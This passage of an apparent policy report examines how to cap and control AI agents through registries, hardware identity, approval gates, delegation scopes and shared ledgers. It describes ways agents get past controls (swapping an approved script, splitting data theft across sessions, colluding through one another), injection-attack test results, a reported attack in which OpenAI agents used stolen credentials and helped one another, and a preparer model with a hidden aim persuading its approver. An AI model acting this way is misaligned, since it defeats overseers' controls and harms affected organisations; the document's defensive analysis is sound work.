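A card network, web host or online shop that wanted to limit what one model's agents buy or do on its service would need to know which model each agent runs on. A *registry*, a record that links agents or their providers to a responsible person or organisation, could supply this information. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several, mostly to help identify who is responsible when an agent does harm. None was designed to limit a model's total authority or resources, so a cap would need more than these registries offer.

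### What a cap needs from a registry

In a deployment-wide cap, a ledger measures what each instance uses, and a registry can show which instances belong in the total. A full registry would record four things about each agent:

- whether it is running
- which model it runs on
- which principal it acts for
- what authority it has, such as permissions and spending limits, and who granted it

Few caps need all four. Capping a model's total spending requires knowing only which model each agent runs, as long as somebody records each payment. Capping the number of instances also requires an up-to-date list of running agents. A rule against dangerous combinations of permissions requires knowing each agent's authority and which agents can reach each other. The principal matters if one customer shouldn't be able to use up the whole budget, or if someone needs to quickly find a person to stop an agent.

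A developer that serves its own model already knows which model and which customer account are behind each request. A registry would be more useful to the owners of the shops, banks and websites where agents act, because they usually can't tell which model an agent runs on.

### From chat sessions to agents

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and nine co-authors set out the idea of giving IDs to instances of AI systems in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They compared an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and can be used to look up its maintenance history. An ID contains an identifier for one instance and attributes such as test results, past incidents or the name of the company running the instance. It can also link the instance to others it started, so an investigator who caught one agent in an influence campaign could look for the rest.

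This scheme defines an instance very narrowly. A chat session is one instance, and asking for a new version of an answer creates another, so a count of IDs would rise as users retried answers they disliked. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, mainly where AI systems can have large effects, as in financial transactions. A payment service could slow down instances without an ID but should still serve them.

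*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) compares agent IDs to the process IDs in an operating system. An operating system gives each running program a number, so the computer's owner can see what the program uses and restrict it. That is close to what a cap needs, but the operating system also starts every program and controls the memory and processing time they share, and nobody has that control over agents on the internet. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded that it was too early to judge whether agent identity schemes would work at scale.

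### The August 2026 workshop design

Hadfield and colleagues describe a more concrete design from a workshop held on 8 and 9 August 2026, with 25 participants from universities, AI labs, standards bodies, regulators and industry. To see how the design would work, suppose a furniture maker wants an agent to buy timber.

The agent first registers with a third-party registry, which records the furniture maker as its principal. The registry issues a *pairwise pseudonymous identifier*. Like a licence plate, the identifier doesn't name the company but lets the registry look it up. The registry also stores an *agent profile* with further details.

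When the agent contacts a timber supplier, the supplier decides how much to check. For a $50 order, it might ignore the agent's identifier or only confirm that it exists. For a $50,000 order, it might ask who authorised the agent to spend that much, and turn the order down if it gets no answer.

If the timber arrives and nobody pays, the supplier can ask the registry to trace the agent to the furniture maker. A neutral third party, called an *escrow*, can hold the sensitive records and would release them only through due process of law, after an agent had caused harm.

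Hadfield and colleagues want every profile to include the agent bill of materials, which lists the agent's models, and to identify the principal, the scope of the agent's authority and whoever approved it. Some profiles could add the agent's purpose. The profile would cover three of the four things on the list, but not whether the agent is running, because the design doesn't require agents to report when they start and stop.

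The pseudonyms create another difficulty for a cap. In identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that each service sees a different identifier for the same user, so services can't match their records. If the agent registry worked this way, two timber suppliers couldn't tell that they were dealing with the same agent, and only the registry could add up its orders.

Turning the design into a cap would therefore mean making the optional checks compulsory. Suppliers would have to report each order before accepting it, and the registry would keep a running total for every model. Hadfield and colleagues don't propose this. They expect industry to adopt the design voluntarily at first, without a new law or government body, and companies would have little reason to volunteer for a registry that could block their orders.

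### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee. It is largely about competition. It would let people choose which agents shop or manage their accounts for them on large online platforms, and stop the platforms from favouring their own agents.

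The discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) would register the companies that provide AI agents, although the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) had promised a "registry of trusted, secure AI agents" in June. Platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to offer interfaces for agents, and each provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before its agents used them. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves when they register. It or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the introduced bill as registering providers, as the draft does.

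The draft doesn't require providers to report how many agents they run or on which models. A provider might use several models, and hundreds of providers might use the same one. Anyone who runs an agent for their own use also counts as a provider, so a person with one agent and a company with a million would each have one entry.

The draft lets a platform restrict a provider that exceeds the platform's usage expectations, which amounts to a shared limit on all of that provider's agents there. Each limit covers only one platform, so if ten platforms each allowed 100,000 orders a day, the provider's agents could still place a million a day. The limits must also be proportionate to the platform's own costs and risks, so they would be hard to use against harm to anyone else.

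The FTC could also deregister a provider for breaking the rules, and platforms could then refuse all of its agents. This is the closest the bill comes to stopping a whole fleet, but it would apply only on large platforms, and other providers' agents using the same model would keep running.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, a year to produce standards for finding and controlling agents inside an organisation's own computer systems. Most organisations would not have to follow the standards, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

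According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the standards would call for a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents" on an organisation's systems. They would also cover how to verify who built and operates each agent, monitor it in real time and revoke its access at any moment. Gottheimer said that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country" (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). That overstates the bill, because a government issues driver's licences and keeps a central record of them, while each organisation would keep its own inventory of agents.

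Of the two bills, this one comes closer to counting running agents. A hospital that followed the standards would know how many agents were on its network and could shut them out. But the sponsors' description includes no maximum and no total across different organisations' inventories. If a regulator collected the inventories, it would have to remove duplicates, because an agent that worked on both a hospital's and a supplier's systems would appear in both.

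| Proposal | Running agents | Model | Principal | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *IDs for AI Systems* | One ID for each instance | Can be included | Can be included for high-stakes uses | No set entry |
| Workshop design | Registered agents, running or not | Listed in the profile | Recorded behind a pseudonym | Listed with whoever approved it |
| AI AGENT Act, June draft | Not counted | Not recorded | Provider only | Set by the user and the FTC's terms |
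| Stop Rogue AI Act | Counted within each organisation | Builder verified, model not mentioned | Operator verified | Controlled by each organisation |

Rules elsewhere also tend to cover products rather than running copies. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, but *IDs for AI Systems* points out that people may still not know which one. The act also provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, and China has required companies to file certain algorithms with its internet regulator since 2022. Either could have a single entry for a system used by a million agents.

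### Short lives and shared names

A registry that listed every running agent would have to keep up with how quickly they start. If N agents are running at a time and each lasts T seconds on average, the number of new registrations per second is

λ = N / T.

OpenAI had roughly 6 million instances in late 2025. If they lasted ten minutes on average, the registry would have to add 10,000 agents every second and remove as many. If they lasted only 20 milliseconds, it would have to add 300 million a second.

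The practical answer is to register only the first agent and make its descendants use its identifier and budget. The registry would no longer show how many agents were running, but a ledger could still add up the resources they used. This works as long as each descendant carries proof of where it came from. That proof could be lost when an agent delegates work to another company's agent. The June draft of Warner's bill partly addresses this by forbidding an agent to pass a user's authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission.

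Copies of an agent that share one identifier make a registry's count of agents wrong, but they don't necessarily exceed the agent's budget. If a thousand copies of the furniture maker's agent share an identifier, and the budget is assigned to that identifier, the copies share the budget too. A bigger problem is a principal with a thousand identifiers, each with its own budget, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. A registry can detect this by grouping identifiers by principal, unless the principal has spread them over several registries or companies.

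*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes identifying agents partly by a *model hash*, a short code computed from the model. Every copy of a release has the same hash, so the hash can't tell copies apart, but a cap can use it to cover them as a group. However, even slight retraining changes the hash, so the retrained model would get a separate budget.

An operator could also register one model and then run another. Ramil and colleagues criticise the earlier *Zero-Trust* framework for relying on an outside organisation to vouch for the hash, because an attacker who took over that organisation could have it vouch for the wrong model. They also propose comparing the agent's behaviour over time with what its registered model should produce. This might expose an operator who had named a rival's model because the budget for the real one was full. The comparison would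 probably work less well on a fine-tuned or distilled copy, which can behave much like the original.

### Agents that never register

Agents have to register only if someone turns away those that haven't. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that services which deal only with agents could require an ID, but that this is harder for services that also deal with people or ordinary software. Davis Wright Tremaine observes that Warner's bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. Such an agent could presumably avoid both the special interface and the registry.

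A registry can do little about agents that use somebody else's credentials, as the July attack shows. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days later. Even if every OpenAI agent had carried an ID, these agents would have had no reason to show theirs, because they were already using Hugging Face credentials that they had found online. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that IDs could also be stolen, in which case the thief's activity would count against the victim's budget.

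Tight caps would make this worse, since registered agents would face a limit that unregistered agents escaped. Slowing each unregistered agent separately, in the spirit of *IDs for AI Systems*, would do little against somebody who could start thousands. A service could instead put all unregistered agents into one small shared budget. Nobody would then gain by starting more agents, though one attacker could use up the budget and lock out everyone else who relied on it. The service would also have to tell agents from people, and people might have to keep proving that they are human.

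### Software credentials and hardware credentials

Most proposals rely on software credentials. The agent signs messages with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature. Such keys cost almost nothing and work on any computer, including rented ones, but a program can create a million of them or copy one to a million machines.

Drake (2026) proposes attaching agents' identities to physical devices in *Agent Identity Registry System*. Drake published this draft through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. The IETF hasn't adopted the draft, and the October version expires in April 2027. Drake works for 1id.com, which has built a version of the system and would benefit if others used it.

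In the top two tiers, an agent proves that it controls a computer's security chip or a physical security key, such as one that plugs into a USB port. The manufacturer certifies each device, and the registry permanently ties each device to one identity. The agent can add more devices to its identity, but it can't reuse a device to start again under a new name. Lower tiers accept secure areas inside processors, virtual security chips and plain software keys.

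If each identity has a limit of b and its owner has D devices, the total is at most D × b. The formula is the same as for per-agent limits, except that raising D costs money. At $50 a device, giving each of 1,200 agents its own identity would cost $60,000. That would deter a small-time fraudster but not a government or a large company. The devices also don't limit how many agents share an identity, since one chip can sign for any number of copies.

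The total also depends on the number of registries. In the April version, Drake allowed several, and one device could get a different identity in each, so with K registries the total could reach K × D × b. The October version permits only one global registry, though many competing companies can sign agents up. The workshop design doesn't specify the number of registries. If there were several, a budget kept by one wouldn't cover agents registered with the others.

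Tying identities to hardware works less well in cloud computing. Many agents run on rented virtual machines, whose security chips are implemented in software. The cloud company can create as many of these chips as it likes, so Drake doesn't claim that identities in this tier are scarce.

Even when identities are scarce, they leave out much of the information a cap needs. In Drake's April version, the record had no entry for the model, and the human operator's contact address was optional. The design also allows agents with no human operator. *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026), another individual's draft, aims to supply the missing information about the model. It would use hardware to let an agent prove that it is running an authorised model without revealing sensitive data.

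### Registries and surveillance

A system that can trace every agent to its principal could also track people on a scale that few governments have managed. A personal agent may know its user's illnesses, travel plans, purchases and relationships, and anyone certifying the agent's safety might ask for its instructions and stored data. In a country without independent courts, the government could run the registry and search it for critics. Criminals would want the same records, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that IDs could help attackers single out agents and their users.

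The workshop design tries to protect users' privacy with pseudonyms, limits on what the registry collects, and an escrow that releases records only through due process. These measures work well against shops and advertisers, who would see only a code. They are much weaker against a government that controls the courts, because due process then offers no protection. The registry's own logs are also a risk. If a clinic, a bank and a political group each checked the identifier of a user's agent, the logs would show that the user had dealt with all three, even if the registry never saw a message.

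An agent could avoid leaving that trail by carrying a signed credential that the clinic can check without contacting the registry. Ramil and colleagues build on such credentials. But the registry can't total transactions it has no record of. Another party, such as the card network that already handles the payment, would have to keep the total.

Whoever controls a registry can also shut agents out. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, warns that Warner's plan may assume a more independent FTC than the United States now has, because the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. A president could press the FTC to deregister a disfavoured company. Drake avoids this danger by giving nobody the power to revoke an identity and letting each website decide whom it serves. That protects agents from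 a hostile registry, but the registry also couldn't enforce a cap by cutting anyone off.

Capping one model's total requires less personal information than tracing harm does. The card network has to know which model a payment came from and how large it was, but not who the agent's principal is or what the purchase was for. If Damodaran's approach worked, an agent could prove which model it runs on and keep the rest private. Companies and governments could still have to register full profiles, while a personal agent would show only its model. But with that privacy, nobody could tell whether a thousand purchases came from a thousand people or from one person using up everyone else's share.

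## Separation of duties between agents

Separation of duties began in accounting, where the person who prepares a payment may not also approve it. A clerk who could do both could invent a supplier, write its invoice and pay it. If a second person has to approve the payment, the fraud works only if that person helps or makes a mistake. Computer security adopted the rule, and NIST includes it in its catalogue of security controls.

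A budget can't replace separation of duties. Suppose a company's agents may commit $250,000 a day, and a hijacked agent pays a fake supplier $40,000. The payment is within the budget, and a budget low enough to stop it would also stop many honest orders. Under separation of duties, the agent can prepare the payment but can't send it, whatever the amount. Starting more agents with the same permissions doesn't help the attacker, because none of them can approve a payment. The rule doesn't limit how many payments the approver can allow, so a company would want a budget as well.

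*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites an example from Microsoft guidance in which one agent prepares financial transactions and another validates them. It also cites a warning from the company Kovrr that agents can get around this separation by routing their requests through each other.

### A gate outside the model

Jing's own design takes approval away from the model. A planner drafts an action, such as deleting a file. A policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor carries out only the actions that pass the gate, and an auditor reviews the log afterwards. The gate is ordinary software with a file of 17 rules, so its decision doesn't depend on which model proposed the action, and the agent can't change that decision by arguing.

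Each approval works once and covers only the exact file that the gate examined. Jing added both conditions after tests showed that an agent could get a harmless script approved and then swap it for another, or reuse an old approval. Having the executor check the file just before running it raised the share of tampering attacks blocked from 61% to 90%.

The full test had 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions and 122 attacks that disguised a forbidden action, for example by writing a file path in an unusual way. Five of the disguised attacks could never have run, so the table covers the other 117.

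| Controls | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that reads the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design plus a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The full design stopped about two thirds of the attacks. Of the 36 that still succeeded, the sandbox stopped 27, but sandboxing is isolation rather than separation of duties. The sandbox also caused all the refusals of ordinary tasks, because it let agents write to fewer places than the gate did.

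The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that properly tested it took effect. That is nearly the same rate, but they weren't the five attacks the simulation had predicted.

Jing also simply told three models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to get approval before doing anything dangerous. They let through 90–100% of the disguised attacks. This count treats every request for approval as granted, since an agent working alone might approve itself. Jing counted the gate's requests the same way, so a careful human approver might stop more attacks than the table suggests.

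The study doesn't cover agents that work together, but one of its findings matters for large fleets. The log lost about 10% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31% when eight did. A lock fixed this but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

### Authority that shrinks as agents delegate

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a gateway that checks each action against the session's history to enforce bans on combinations of actions, such as reading confidential files and emailing outsiders.

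When a user starts a session, the gateway records a scope with four parts: the resources an agent may touch (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it may not take (X). If the agent hands work to a sub-agent, the gateway combines the agent's scope with the one for the sub-agent's role:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The sub-agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, but it inherits every prohibition in either. Its budget ceilings can't exceed its parent's, and it starts with its parent's past use already deducted. The budgets cover things like irreversible actions, computing cost and potential damage.

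For potential damage, every resource has a score from 0 to 1. An agent's reach is the set of resources in its scope whose scores fit within its remaining budget. Muruaga proves that, at every step of delegation,

reach(sub-agent) ⊆ reach(parent).

The scope can only lose resources, the ceiling can't rise, and the amount already used can't fall, so the sub-agent can't reach anything its parent couldn't.

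Suppose the parent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.2, which leaves 0.8. With Muruaga's example scores, it could still change a customer's record (0.72) but not the production database (0.88). By default, a sub-agent's ceiling is 70% of its parent's, so it would have 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 left. That is enough to change a shared team document (0.40) but not the customer's record.

A second theorem shows that if the list of forbidden combinations of actions covers every outcome the company wants to prevent, and the gateway checks actions one at a time, no series of permitted actions can produce such an outcome. Writing a complete list is the hard part. On InjecAgent, a public set of attacks on agents, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. With one pair of actions missing, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded.

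Muruaga also tested the design on AgentDojo, inserting the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate step to simulate a fully hijacked model. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether a particular model would have fallen for the trick. The gateway reduced the success rate of data theft from 75–100%, depending on the kind of work and the method of theft, to zero. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that altered things such as calendars and scheduled payments, mainly because the gateway also compared each action with the task the user had declared.

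The design is much weaker against a single harmful action that the agent has permission to take. In InjecAgent, 60.4% of attacks aimed at direct harm still succeeded, because the gateway doesn't check details such as who receives a payment.

Agents also completed fewer of their users' tasks. The completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. Under the stricter setting, completion of banking tasks fell from 68.8% to 50.0%. A company might accept that loss for an agent with access to payroll but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

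### Sibling agents and separate sessions

Muruaga's theorem on shrinking reach covers a single chain of delegation, from a user to an agent, then to its sub-agent, and so on. The paper doesn't establish whether two sub-agents of the same parent share a counter, and the theorem would hold even if they didn't. With separate counters, ten sub-agents in the example above could each have 0.5 left. If each changed a shared document, the total would be 4.0, although the session began with a ceiling of 1.0.

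An operator could close this gap by keeping one counter for the whole session, much like the ledgers in Mohammadi's design. Sibling sub-agents do appear to share the history of actions, because Muruaga requires the gateway to check their actions in sequence when they run simultaneously.

Separate sessions are a bigger problem for a deployment-wide cap. In one of Muruaga's tests, an attacker split a theft across two sessions, reading in one and sending in the other, and the gateway allowed it because each session starts with a fresh budget and an empty history. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on separate tasks when they began to help one another, so a history kept for each task would not have shown what they did together.

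Merging all the histories would not work well. Over a week, a company's agents have good reasons both to read confidential files and to email outsiders. If the gateway forbade that combination across the whole company, one agent reading a confidential file would stop all the others from emailing outsiders.

Tracking the data would be more practical. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records which files each new file came from. In the paper's example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a report. The monitor treats the report as containing those rows and can stop the agent from sending it, even though the auditor is an approved recipient.

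The monitor caught 89.2% of 120 violations. When Hossain and colleagues used it to block actions, harmful actions fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. In principle, a company's own systems could carry these records from one session to the next. An agent could still break this chain of records by posting the data on an outside website for another agent to find.

### When the approver is a copy of the preparer

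Jing and Muruaga both leave most decisions to ordinary software, which works when somebody can write down the rule. Deciding whether an invoice is genuine often takes judgement, so a company might ask a second agent to approve payments, and that agent may well be a copy of the one that prepared them.

Suppose agents prepare 10,000 bad payments, and each of two checks misses 5% of them. The first check lets 500 through. If the second check's mistakes are independent of the first's, it misses 5% of those 500, so 25 get past both. If both checks always miss the same payments, the second catches none of the 500.

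Real checkers fall somewhere between these extremes. If each misses a share p of bad payments and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If two checks each miss 5% of the payments they should stop (p), and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.4, both checks will miss 2.15% of those payments, or 215 in 10,000. Two independent checks would both miss only 25.

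Measured correlations between language models are about that high or higher. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their mistakes was 0.39. A panel of n judges with average correlation ρ provides roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes, so the nine models were worth only about 2.2. However many more judges with the same correlation joined the panel, it could never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

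Other panels had similar results. Ten judges provided about 3.5 independent votes in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), and 21 provided about 2.6 in *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested models that label products for online shops. A company that had ten copies of a model vote on every payment would therefore get far less protection than ten independent votes would provide.

Most of these comparisons are between different models, but exact copies have an additional weakness. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. Checking improved results least when a model checked its own answers and most when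 it checked those of a model from another family.

A copy can still be useful if it has a different job or different evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives the example of a checker that looks up one disputed claim in its source. An approving agent that looks up the supplier's bank details itself could catch a false account number, even if it would have trusted the invoice as readily as the first agent did.

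### A model from another developer

Having another developer's model approve payments would be the simplest remedy, but it restores less independence than one might expect. In Kohli's study, the correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. *SynthAVE* found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families.

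*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. The correlation between the mistakes of a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model was 0.60, versus 0.41 between those of people and models. The table applies these correlations to the example of 10,000 bad payments.

| Two checkers | Correlation | Bad payments both miss |
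|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 25 |
| Different families, *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 187 |
| Different developers, Kohli | 0.39 | 210 |
| People and a model, Shi and colleagues | 0.41 | 220 |
| Same developer, Kohli | 0.44 | 234 |
| Same family, *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 277 |
| Claude Sonnet and Gemini, Shi and colleagues | 0.60 | 310 |
| Always fail together | 1 | 500 |

These numbers are only a rough guide, because none of the studies tested payments and their models made mistakes much more often than 5% of the time. Rows from different studies may also differ because the studies used different tasks. Within each study, switching from the same model family to a different one reduced missed payments by 10% for Kohli and by about a third for *SynthAVE*.

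Better models may not solve the problem of agents making the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

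Experiments with actual reviews are somewhat more encouraging. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models looked for 150 errors planted in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4, a rival developer's model, raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many errors as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

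The reviewer's ability matters. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review each other's programs. Claude's review raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that worked from 71.6% to 89.7%, while GPT-5.5's review of its own programs raised it to 84.5%. But GPT-5.5's review reduced the share of Claude's programs that worked from 91.4% to 82.8%, because reviewers could rewrite the programs and GPT-5.5 broke some that had worked. An approver that can only accept or refuse couldn't break working programs, but it could still refuse them.

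Some proposals already mix models. *The End of Code Review* (2026) recommends that several reviewing agents, possibly built on different models, should have to agree before they approve a change to software. A company could go further and treat all copies of a model as one party. For every payment, the rule would be

model(preparer) ≠ model(approver).

This rule extends separation of duties to a whole model without requiring anyone to count copies. A million copies of one model could prepare payments, but they couldn't complete any by themselves. Because the rule applies to one payment at a time, it also wouldn't forbid everything, as a ban on combined permissions across all of a model's customers would. The company would need to know reliably which model each agent runs on, and it should probably count fine-tuned copies as the same model.

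The case for this rule is stronger when the preparer might have a hidden bad aim than when it might make an honest mistake, because a copy of the preparer would probably have the same aim, whereas another developer's model might not. The studies above measured mistakes, so they don't show how often a second model would catch deliberate wrongdoing. The preparer might also persuade the approver, or an instruction planted in an invoice might fool both.

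Having a second model review the work also takes time and money. In Xiang and colleagues' test, having Claude review GPT-5.5's work raised the cost from $0.19 to $0.44 per task and nearly tripled the time. The extra cost and delay seem reasonable for checking a $50,000 order, but not for checking every web search.

### A human approver

People's mistakes are generally less alike than models'. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models.

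But a person who sees the model's answer first loses some of that independence. In Shi and colleagues' study, panels of three people working alone were right on 36.7% of the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong. When people could choose from answers suggested by a Sonnet model, the figure fell to 20.6%. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so a company that measured only accuracy would not notice the loss. An approver should therefore examine the evidence and decide before seeing the agent's recommendation.

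How well people catch unsafe requests also depends heavily on what the approval screen shows. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse agents' requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt that described only the next action, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. They approved 32.5% with a full log of earlier steps and 24.2% with a screen that linked the relevant steps together. The difference between the log and the linked screen could be due to chance, but the benefit of showing the history is much clearer. The volunteers also approved slightly fewer safe requests with the linked screen (85.8%) than with the ordinary prompt (91.7%).

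The median decision took 33 seconds with the linked screen, twice as long as with the ordinary prompt. In Mohammadi's simulation, a thousand purchasing agents would propose roughly 3,000 orders in a day. At that pace, checking them all would take about 28 hours, or the full working day of three or four people. If these reviewers did no better than the volunteers, they would still approve about a quarter of the unsafe orders.

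Human approvers might well do worse, because people who approve hundreds of routine requests stop reading them carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends a person five requests a day may be safer than one that sends five hundred. Some users turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Software or another developer's model would therefore have to handle most routine orders, leaving people time to check the few that could do the most harm.

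## Enforcing one total across a single developer's customers

A deployment-wide cap is easiest to enforce when one developer holds the only copies of a model's weights and controls every machine that runs them. Even then, the developer often can't see what a request led to, and it has to keep one count across many data centres.

### What the developer can see

Suppose a furniture maker runs a purchasing agent on a model it buys access to directly from the developer. The furniture maker's software sends the developer the agent's instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools the model may request, including one that places orders. The developer's server checks the furniture maker's access key and limits, then runs the model. The model might answer with a *tool call*, a short structured request, in this case to order $15,000 of timber from a particular supplier.

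The model can only request the order through a tool call. The furniture maker's software receives the call and might place the order at once, ask a manager first, or discard the request because the company is only testing the agent. If the agent has more work to do, the software normally sends the result back to the model, so the developer may see that the supplier accepted. If the order was the agent's last step, the developer may hear nothing more, and it probably won't learn about a refund three weeks later.

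The developer therefore has an exact count of tokens and a good count of the actions its model requested, but a poor count of the actions that happened. It could count every order the model requests against the budget, but that would include tests and orders that a manager rejected. Customers also name their own tools, so the name may not show what a tool does. A tool called "submit" might send a note to a colleague or file a tax return.

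The developer knows much more about tools that it runs on its own servers, such as web search or a sandbox for running programs, because it carries out those actions itself and can record the results. A developer that wanted to cap external actions could sensibly start with these tools.

Other companies may stand between the developer and the person using the agent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes developers from inference providers, which host and run models, and from deployers, which offer models or applications to users. A deployer that sells a purchasing application to 500 furniture makers might send all their requests under one access key. The developer's total would still be right, but the developer would see one customer instead of 500 and couldn't tell whether one furniture maker was using up the others' share.

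### Sales through cloud companies

Developers also sell their models through cloud companies. If a furniture maker uses Anthropic's Claude through Google Cloud, its account is with Google, and Google checks its quota. The table shows what each party can learn when the furniture maker's agent orders timber.

| Party | Tokens used | Order the model asked for | Whether the order went through |
|---|---|---|---|
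| Developer selling directly | Yes | Yes | Only if the customer's software reports it |
| Cloud company reselling the model | Yes, for its own customers | Technically yes | Only if the customer's software reports it |
| Developer whose model the cloud company serves | Depends on their contract | Depends on their contract | Probably not |
| Furniture maker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timber supplier | No | Only as an ordinary order | Yes |

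Google doesn't explain in its quota documentation what data Anthropic receives about this traffic. Anthropic presumably gets at least the totals it needs to be paid, but a monthly total would arrive too late to stop a burst that lasts an hour. If Anthropic capped only its direct service, a customer it refused could buy the same model from Google a minute later. A cap on all use of the model would require each reseller either to report usage within seconds or to enforce part of the cap itself.

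### One count at several sites

The strictest way to keep one total is to check a central ledger before each request. This adds a delay to every answer, and a fault in the ledger stops the whole service. It also creates a bottleneck, because every request worldwide would have to update the same total, whereas a developer can update millions of customers' balances separately.

One alternative is to divide the budget in advance. Site i gets a share sᵢ, and the shares add up to the budget:

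Σ sᵢ = B.

As long as no site exceeds its share, the total can't exceed B, even if the sites lose contact with each other. The drawback is that some sites may refuse work while others have budget left. Suppose a budget of $500 million a day is split equally among five sites, and customers want $150 million of work at the first site, $120 million at the second, and $90 million, $60 million and $40 million at the others. The $460 million total is within the budget, but each site has only $100 million, so the first two refuse $70 million of work while the other three leave $110 million unused.

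The sites could instead count locally and compare their totals at intervals. That wastes nothing, but the sites can overshoot. If K sites each charge v a second to the budget and synchronise every T seconds, the overshoot can approach

K × v × T.

Five sites that each charge $2,000 a second and synchronise every 30 seconds can exceed the budget by up to 5 × $2,000 × 30 = $300,000. The worst case occurs when they synchronise just before the budget runs out, because a little money is left and every site keeps serving customers until the next synchronisation.

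If each site also subtracts what it has spent since the last comparison, the worst-case overspend falls to $240,000, which happens when exactly $60,000 remains. Each site can spend $60,000 in 30 seconds, so all five spend the same $60,000 and charge $300,000 in total.

An overshoot of $300,000 matters more when the cap covers a shorter period. Five sites that together charge $10,000 a second would charge $864 million in a day, and $300,000 is about 0.03% of that, so under a daily cap the developer could set the sites to stop $300,000 early. Under a cap of $600,000 a minute, the same margin would take up half the budget.

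The formula also assumes that the sites stay connected. A site that lost its connection for an hour and kept serving customers could charge $7.2 million by itself. To keep the overshoot within bounds, a site has to stop serving customers when it misses a comparison. Commercial spending limits, such as Cloudflare's, are looser.

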